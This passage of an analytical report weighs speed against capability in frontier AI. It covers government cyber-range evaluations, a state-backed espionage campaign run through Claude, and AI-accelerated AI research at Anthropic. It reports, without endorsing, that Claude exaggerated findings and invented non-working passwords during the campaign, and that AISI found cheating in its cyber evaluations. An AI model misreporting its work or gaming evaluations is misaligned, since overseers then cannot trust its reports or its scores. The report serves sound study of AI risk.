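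If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 93% chance of getting past each one would complete about one attack in ten. At 98% per step, it would complete about half.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them finished either range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

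| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not stated | 3 of 10 |

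Each version of Mythos made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be luck. Two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Earlier models had completed at most 1.4 of its seven steps on average, and the first version of Mythos had got stuck in a part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network.

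The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If all the steps in a range were equally hard, three successes in ten attempts at the seven-step range would imply about an 84% chance of completing each step, while the same model's six in ten on the 32-step range, The Last Ones, would imply about 98%. Steps within a range also differ in difficulty. The best attempt in the seven-model study completed 22 steps of The Last Ones, but those would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole range. The last ten steps would therefore take the expert about three times as long per step as the first 22.

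These ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

### Ten times the tokens

An attacker who can't get a better model can still run their current one for longer, which takes money but no technical skill. In the seven-model study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit.

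Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. Switching to the first version of Mythos at the same token budget added about another six. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to get as far on average as Mythos did with 100 million, so it would have to run ten times as fast or ten times as long. Nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and it might well not, because the later steps are harder.

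Larger token budgets also let models solve some tasks they had not solved with smaller ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that suite were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million.

A difference in token budget can look like a difference in capability, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos show. AISI has six single-skill tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so for only five. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. An operator who could run GPT-5.5 fast enough would have had no reason to prefer Mythos for these six tasks.

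Extra tokens helped older models much less. GPT-4o's progress on The Last Ones flattened early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, while newer models were still advancing at 100 million tokens. AISI says that many older models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Once such a model has made a fatal error or committed to an approach that can't work, more tokens only prolong the failed attempt.

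AISI stopped GPT-4o at 10 million tokens, so we can't rule out a late recovery, but it had completed only 1.7 of 32 steps. In the separate token-budget tests, AISI also gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work, which may explain some of the gain at large budgets. However, newer models gained more than older ones with similar software, so the ability to use extra time seems to be partly a capability. GPT-4o had very little of that ability, and running it ten times as fast would mostly have produced failed attacks sooner.

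Extra time works better when the two models are already close in capability. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test other companies' security, found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on its tests. But giving GPT-5.5 more time often matched or beat Mythos at a lower cost, according to The Decoder. The exception was a set of flaws in a protected part of Chrome's code, where only Mythos succeeded.

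### A harder range

By the middle of 2026, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough to separate the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, in a comparison AISI published in July. AISI then built tougher ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker to find.

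On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range took five months to design and build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

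This is the best evidence in these tests for a threshold that more attempts wouldn't overcome. Sol was the leading model on the old range but made no successful attack on the new one, while its successor never failed. AISI said the two Astra models did original security research during the test, which it hadn't seen models do on earlier ranges. Still, Sol's failures don't prove that its chance of success was zero, and a much larger budget might have helped.

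On other hard tests, Sol was weaker than Astra but still capable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with Sol's 34. A state with Sol could therefore compete for some targets but not others.

The two Astra models differed mainly in speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models can do the task, but if a company needed 24 hours to notice an intruder and shut it out, only the newer model would typically finish in time.

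GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. Opus 4.6 might need a billion tokens to match Mythos on the easier range, which would take nearly nine days at the pace of that run.

Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in important ways. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. But AISI calls its findings a lower bound, since better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

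*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic study of other ranges, found less impressive results for models from the first half of the year. Leading systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run and they struggled with long chains of steps. They also left warning signs when the network was defended.

### Can many small models find the same flaws?

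Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. It said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised the most prominent flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The larger gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, while another model declared the code safe.

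Fort concluded that a defender would do better with a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere than with one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This is an argument for throughput over capability, and it would also apply to attackers.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a system that can run on many models. But Fort acknowledged that the experiment didn't require the small models to search a whole program or produce a working attack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models received very detailed hints, including where to look and what kind of flaw to look for.

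Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much those hints mattered. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the entire files containing the same two flaws and ran each model eight times per file. A model named the right part of the code as its main finding in only three of the 80 runs, and no run gave a complete explanation. Results improved greatly when Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function. The five models included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so even strong models had trouble finding the flaws in an entire file.

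Repeated runs could still help find flaws. Semgrep itself says that running a cheap model ten times makes sense if it costs a tenth as much. But somebody then has to separate the real findings from the false ones, and the small models did this badly. Fort showed six of them the FreeBSD code with the flaw already repaired, three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. This probably exaggerates how often they would raise false alarms elsewhere, because the repaired code looks very much like the flawed code.

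A much lower false-positive rate would still cause trouble. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a cheap model catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The program's owner would have to sort through about 510 reports to find the ten real flaws. A model that can turn a flaw into a working attack can check its own findings, because the attack only works if the flaw is real. Greater capability at this later stage therefore makes a large, cheap search more valuable.

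AISLE's own system surrounds its models with such checks. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, says the system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This is good evidence that Mythos missed some flaws, but it doesn't show how many of Mythos's discoveries AISLE would have made without help.

### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a broader test of what cheaper models can do. On short, single-skill tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges, but the longer lag is what one would expect if small weaknesses matter more in long chains of steps.

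GLM-5.2's progress on The Last Ones also shows that efficiency isn't enough. It reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the necessary security skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less, so DeepSeek is the better choice for anyone with many such tasks. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so one Opus attempt cost as much as 71 DeepSeek attempts. But Opus 4.5 never finished the attack, and DeepSeek got less far on average, so spending the same money on DeepSeek would produce more unfinished attacks rather than a takeover.

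Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first completed it. Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Two of those models had succeeded more often, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. If Kimi's true chance of success is one in ten, nine attempts would give it better odds of succeeding at least once than a single attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. But one success in ten is very thin evidence, so the number of attempts needed could be anywhere from two to several hundred.

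In the same tests, more attempts looked much less promising on one task. ExploitBench contains 41 known browser flaws. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, reports that the most capable models achieved the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target, on an average of 20 of them. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 also had no verified successes on the Irregular challenges that separated Astra from Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

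### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers have also used a model for its speed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

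Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. In one of the report's examples, a stage took Claude one to four hours and its operator two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could have supervised about 25 such attacks at once.

The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools. Anthropic saw little that was technically new and concluded that the attackers' advantage came from organising existing tools on a large scale. This kind of advantage is closer to OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, which is mainly about scale, than to its Critical level.

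Capability still mattered, because the attackers could use Claude's speed fully only if it could work for long stretches without them. In the attacks Anthropic had reported on in June 2025, people directed much more of the work. Even in this campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. People had to check its claims, which made the campaign slower than the number of operations per second suggests.

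Security experts doubted parts of the account, particularly the 80 to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no records that would let outsiders check the figure. The company also benefits from its conclusion that defenders need more AI.

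Even if the figure is right, it measures only a share of the work, and the few minutes people spent choosing a target or approving an attack may have mattered more than hours of routine searching. A high rate of operations doesn't show that speed caused the successes either, since ordinary scanning software is also very fast. To know how much Claude contributed, we would need to know how many of the 30 organisations the same group could have broken into without it. The campaign is decent evidence that AI can raise an attacker's throughput, but we can't infer much from it about how many extra break-ins resulted.

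### When defenders respond

An attacker with a fast, weak model gains much less from repeated attempts if the defender may notice a failed attempt and block the attacker. The table applies the earlier formula for this case to a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts and one that succeeds in 60%.

| Share of failures the defender notices | Weaker model gets in | Stronger model gets in |
|---|---|---|
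| None | almost certainly, in time | almost certainly, in time |
| One in five | 36% | 88% |
| Half | 18% | 75% |
| All | 10% | 60% |

When the defender notices half the failures, the stronger model is about four times as likely to succeed, no matter how fast the weaker one works. Good detection therefore makes the attacker's capability more important relative to speed. It also makes results from undefended ranges less useful for predicting real attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

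Defenders also need speed, particularly in making repairs. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that organisations with early access to Mythos had found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, in some cases twice as many as they would normally find in a year. If an organisation in that position can repair only about as many flaws as it used to find, it now has two years of repairs waiting, and a model better at finding flaws would add to the backlog.

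Early access also gives only a short head start, because open models soon catch up. An organisation that takes a year to repair a flaw loses most of the benefit of finding it first. Haigh advised organisations to find and fix flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Publishing a patch can reduce the capability an attacker needs, because it draws attention to the code that contained the flaw. Fort's small models did well once they were shown where to look. After a patch is published, the outcome depends largely on how fast attackers work compared with how fast everyone else installs it.

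RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. An organisation that removes a capable intruder but doesn't repair all the damage may therefore leave an opening for a model too weak to break in by itself.

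## Evidence from AI research: faster researchers or better ones

The organisation with the best hacking model usually keeps that lead for only a few months. It could gain much more if its AI systems also helped to build their successors. Many forecasters therefore care more about AI research than about any other use of AI. A lead in AI research could widen every other lead, from cyber attack to weapons design, and might even become a decisive strategic advantage.

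Such a leader resembles the first of Kokotajlo's two cars, which can pull further ahead in distance while its lead in seconds stays the same. If a developer is four months ahead when its systems make its research 20 times as fast, its lead in capability could grow to nearly seven years of progress at the old rate.

### Waiting for experiments

A researcher with an idea for improving a language model usually has to train a model to find out whether the idea works. That can take hours or weeks, and thinking faster doesn't shorten it. If waiting takes up a share *w* of research time, and everything else goes *s* times as fast, then:

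overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, making the labour ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast labour would just double its speed.

| Share of time spent waiting | Labour 10 times as fast | Labour 50 times as fast | Upper limit |
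|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Extra copies of an AI researcher help when each training run is slow but chips are plentiful, because ten copies can run ten experiments at once. If all the chips are busy, more copies only make the queue longer.

People can also limit speed. Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

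For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research group Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much a huge supply of fast labour would speed up AI progress. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee at a company. The copies have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much labour, while its computing power keeps growing at the usual rate. Most of the five expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint, and their guesses for the pace of progress ranged from two to 20 times the present one.

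The copies are no more skilled than the people they replace, so this largely isolates the effects of speed and numbers. By the formula, thinking 30 times as fast would double the pace if researchers spent about half their time waiting. A twentyfold gain would require them to spend less than 2% of their time waiting, which seems implausible for present-day research. The optimistic guesses therefore make sense only if the company uses its extra labour to reduce the waiting. The guesses also come from five people, whom Forethought found through its own contacts and interviewed in March 2024.

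### Getting more from each experiment

Needing fewer experiments reduces both waiting and thinking time, as it did for the two systems developing a new material. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, a researcher who needs half as many experiments finishes as quickly as a colleague of ordinary judgement who thinks infinitely fast. A researcher who needs half as many and also thinks ten times as fast finishes 3.6 times as fast as an ordinary researcher.

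Speed can produce some of this improvement. A fast researcher can use the hours of waiting to plan the next experiment more carefully, look for bugs, or stop a training run once it has clearly failed. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much these things would help. One argued that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anybody could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If one experiment in a hundred is worth as much as the other 99 together, a company that could choose the ten most promising, including that one, would get over half the value from a tenth of the experiments.

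Fast labour also makes small experiments more attractive, because coding time is usually their main constraint. But their results don't always carry over to large models. One interviewee suggested that training on human ratings might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that ran thousands of small experiments could reject such a technique by mistake.

Some of the most important advances in AI showed up in small experiments. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was already clearly better than earlier designs in experiments that used roughly a ten-millionth of the computation of a leading 2025 training run. The transformer may be unusual, since an improvement that large is easy to notice in a small model. Judging which small-scale results to trust is part of the same skill as choosing experiments, and thinking faster doesn't automatically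 improve that skill.

### Three imaginary companies

People who accept the bottleneck arithmetic may still underestimate the benefit of better labour. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, try to show this by imagining a company with worse labour than today's. They compare three companies that use the same total amount of computation, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

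| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

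AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Readers are supposed to ignore the advantage of being able to run a single experiment for decades.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks, to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they conclude that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly better, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

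Even this argument for a large speed-up assumes that a shortage of computing power greatly slows research. Greenblatt and Lifland expect AutomatedCorp to make only about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp, even though it has 2,500 times as many researcher-hours and all its researchers are better.

They consider several reasons why the two steps might not be equivalent:

- A week may be too short for people to get properly started on anything. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this probably makes the step down harsher than the step up, and suggest giving SlowCorp's staff two weeks.
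- SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people of that standard. If a few outstanding researchers produce most of the progress, losing them does more harm than adding thousands like them does good.
- Extra staff get in each other's way more as a company grows. The comparison allows for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while increasing AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold.
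- Companies may already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases it.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance between staff and chips matters much. AI researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much computation as in 2012, and progress didn't stall at either end of that range. Companies also can't buy employees who think 50 times as fast, so there is no reason to suppose they have already found the right amount of speed.

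A commenter under *Slow corporations* replied that total computation might be the wrong measure. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models, the number of such experiments may have grown very little, because the largest models grew too. Someone answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a much smaller model and run many experiments near that size. Training that model with perhaps a thousandth of the computation would set AutomatedCorp back by a little over four years of progress in methods, which it could make up in about three months at 20 times the normal pace.

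A more serious problem is that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. Today's researchers developed their tools and habits while working with far fewer chips. If a company had always had that many chips and so little labour, it would have automated much more of its work. Some of SlowCorp's imagined failure therefore comes from the sudden change, and there's no reason to expect an equally large benefit for AutomatedCorp.

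Greenblatt and Lifland's best general reply is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no better at research than our median researcher. If the aliens concluded from their current practices that faster thinking would hardly help, we would think they were wrong. We might be in the same position relative to AutomatedCorp. This is a good reason to be unsure about the point at which extra labour stops helping, but it doesn't make a tenfold gain more likely than a threefold one.

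The comparison also can't separate speed from capability, because speed, staff numbers and staff quality all change together. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp gives a rough idea of speed's share. For that step, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that five times the staff do about three times the work. If quality made no difference, and each doubling of labour raised progress by the same percentage, speed would account for a factor of about six in the step's tenfold gain and staff numbers for a factor of 1.7. If the higher quality of NormalCorp's staff alone doubled progress, speed's factor would fall to about 3.5.

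### What ten times the effective compute buys

In a later Redwood Research piece, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Greenblatt did separate the three ways developers can use an increase in effective compute. They can run more copies of a model, run them faster, or make them more skilled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold on the same chips.

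Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. He offers one plausible way of dividing up the gains:

| | For each tenfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times as many | about 1,000 times as many |
| Speed | 1.25 times as fast | about 4 times as fast |
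| Skill | 1.2 standard deviations higher | 7.2 standard deviations higher |

A gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a profession to about the top 12%. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 AI copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person and nearly as good as the best human researchers. A year later there would be 20 million copies, each working 200 times as fast as a person and about six standard deviations better than the best human researchers.

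Speed accounts for the smallest part of the improvement in this breakdown, and even in the starting figure of 50, only a factor of five comes from faster thinking. Greenblatt gets another factor of three because the copies never stop work, two from better coordination, and two from handing easier parts to a cheaper, faster model. Multiplied together, these make 60, which he rounds down to 50. So by this report's definitions, some of the "speed" in such forecasts is better organisation.

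The estimate of skill comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on tests whose human scores are well known, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to 1.4 on the verbal part of a graduate entrance exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation each time on programming and mathematics competitions. Greenblatt got higher estimates, of two to six standard deviations, from the relationship between brain size and IQ and from DeepMind's Go programs.

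He calls the piece more speculative than usual and says the figure for skill has "huge error bars". Exams and competitions also have definite answers, so a model could improve by one standard deviation on them but by much less at choosing experiments, a skill that would matter more in a laboratory short of chips.

### How forecasters treat research taste

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, treats taste separately from coding in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Automated coding helps a company run experiments faster, while better taste helps it learn more from each one.

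The model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes good enough to replace all of a company's coders. In the second, its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, at which point it can do all of the research. In the third, AI improves itself, and the model tracks how long AI takes to far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

Further progress in coding matters less and less as the company runs short of chips for experiments. The fastest scenarios therefore depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. New ideas become harder to find as research goes on, but smarter systems have better taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no more chips and no better coding.

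We can compare the value of taste and speed by combining the model's assumptions with Greenblatt's guess. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% gets about 3.7 times as much out of experiments as a median researcher, about three standard deviations below. At that rate, the 1.2 standard deviations gained from ten times the effective compute would make each experiment about 1.7 times as valuable. If half of research time is spent waiting, working 1.25 times as fast speeds up research by only 11%. Adding three times as many copies, with no loss from dividing the work, raises the gain to 58%, which is still a little less than the gain of about 70% from taste.

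The difference grows with each further tenfold gain. After six such gains, greater speed and more copies together would still not double the pace. Greater skill would make each experiment about 21 times as valuable if the same pattern held that far beyond the best human researchers, but nobody has evidence that it would. The calculation also assumes that exam skill and research taste improve together.

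The AI Futures Project now expects full automation of coding three to five years later than it did in April 2025, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Lifland's own median for full automation, as of December 2025, was mid-2032. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of automated coding.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish between taste and software engineering, so it covers only when AI will automate research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. METR also criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on time horizons. Changing one assumption about how these horizons grow can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Treating taste and engineering as one skill would be reasonable if taste turned out to be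 ordinary engineering judgement applied to larger projects. If taste is a separate skill, automated engineering could arrive well before automated research.

### Can models judge research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence about models' research taste. It tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one.

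Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%, and the others were close enough to 50% that their results might have been due to chance.

Longer reasoning mostly didn't help models choose between proposals. Baig and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for five models, in the standard test and in a version where the model scored one proposal at a time. Only Fable 5 improved in both, with its score in the standard test rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. A faster model could reason for longer by the same deadline, but that would have been of little use to the other four on this task, unlike on the mathematics problems where weaker models caught up by using more tokens.

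The test has only 92 pairs, though. About one in 30 people guessing at random would score 60% or more, and the study covered 19 models, so luck could explain the best score. Fable 5's improvement in both versions makes that less likely. The answers also come from people's preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so people don't have a reliable way to check this kind of judgement either.

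Models do better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) looked at 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgement than its staff. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model faced the same moments, but Anthropic ran the test and used its own model as the judge.

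### Set goals and open questions

Models need much less taste when someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can score the result. METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, compared models with human experts under different time limits. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

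In 2024, the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they found quick improvements first and won the short contests. The human experts won the long ones because they were more capable and made better use of the extra time.

Those agents are now very old, and Anthropic's results suggest that newer models far outperform experts on at least one similar task. The company asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A person with a week would presumably make it faster than that, but probably not 52 times as fast.

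In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so throughput may explain much of the difference. The agents also designed every experiment themselves, which took some skill. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

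Agents have been less successful when people judged their results as research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in the study's two cases, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

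Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may judge work harshly when it differs from their own. Still, extra speed would probably have helped these agents little, because experts would need a lot of time to find the occasional good paper among many bad ones.

### A capability threshold defined by speed

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research as a sustained twofold acceleration of research, rather than as a list of tasks that a model can do. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, so a slow model could cross it by choosing excellent experiments.

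In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but said it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's other figures look much more dramatic. All of these are the company's own:

| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
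| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Research staff's median estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times as much as without AI |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% |
| Overall acceleration of research, August 2026 | less than 2 times |

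Amdahl's law can reconcile these findings. If engineers do half of their work eight times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, they finish the whole only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic also says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It expects the 130 people who answered its survey somewhat overestimated their own gains.

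Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes don't amount to four years of faster research.

The 26% figure covers only work in which Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on Anthropic's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that the share was below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which means that Claude at least did large parts of it under close direction. None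 of it was at AL5.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check them. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's progress has accelerated less than twofold, so it clearly hasn't increased in proportion to throughput. A shortage of chips, slow human review and weak research taste could all be responsible, and Anthropic's figures don't show how much each contributes.

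Anthropic argues that Claude's weak taste in choosing research directions may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Big new ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend only a small part of their time choosing directions, Claude can speed up nearly everything else. This account fits a lot of engineering, but researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic itself says that progress depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results.

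Nobody can directly observe whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because nobody knows how fast its research would have gone without AI. The company has to estimate how much AI has sped up its research, and it has reasons to err in both directions. A high estimate makes its products look impressive, while a low one postpones the precautions that crossing the threshold requires.

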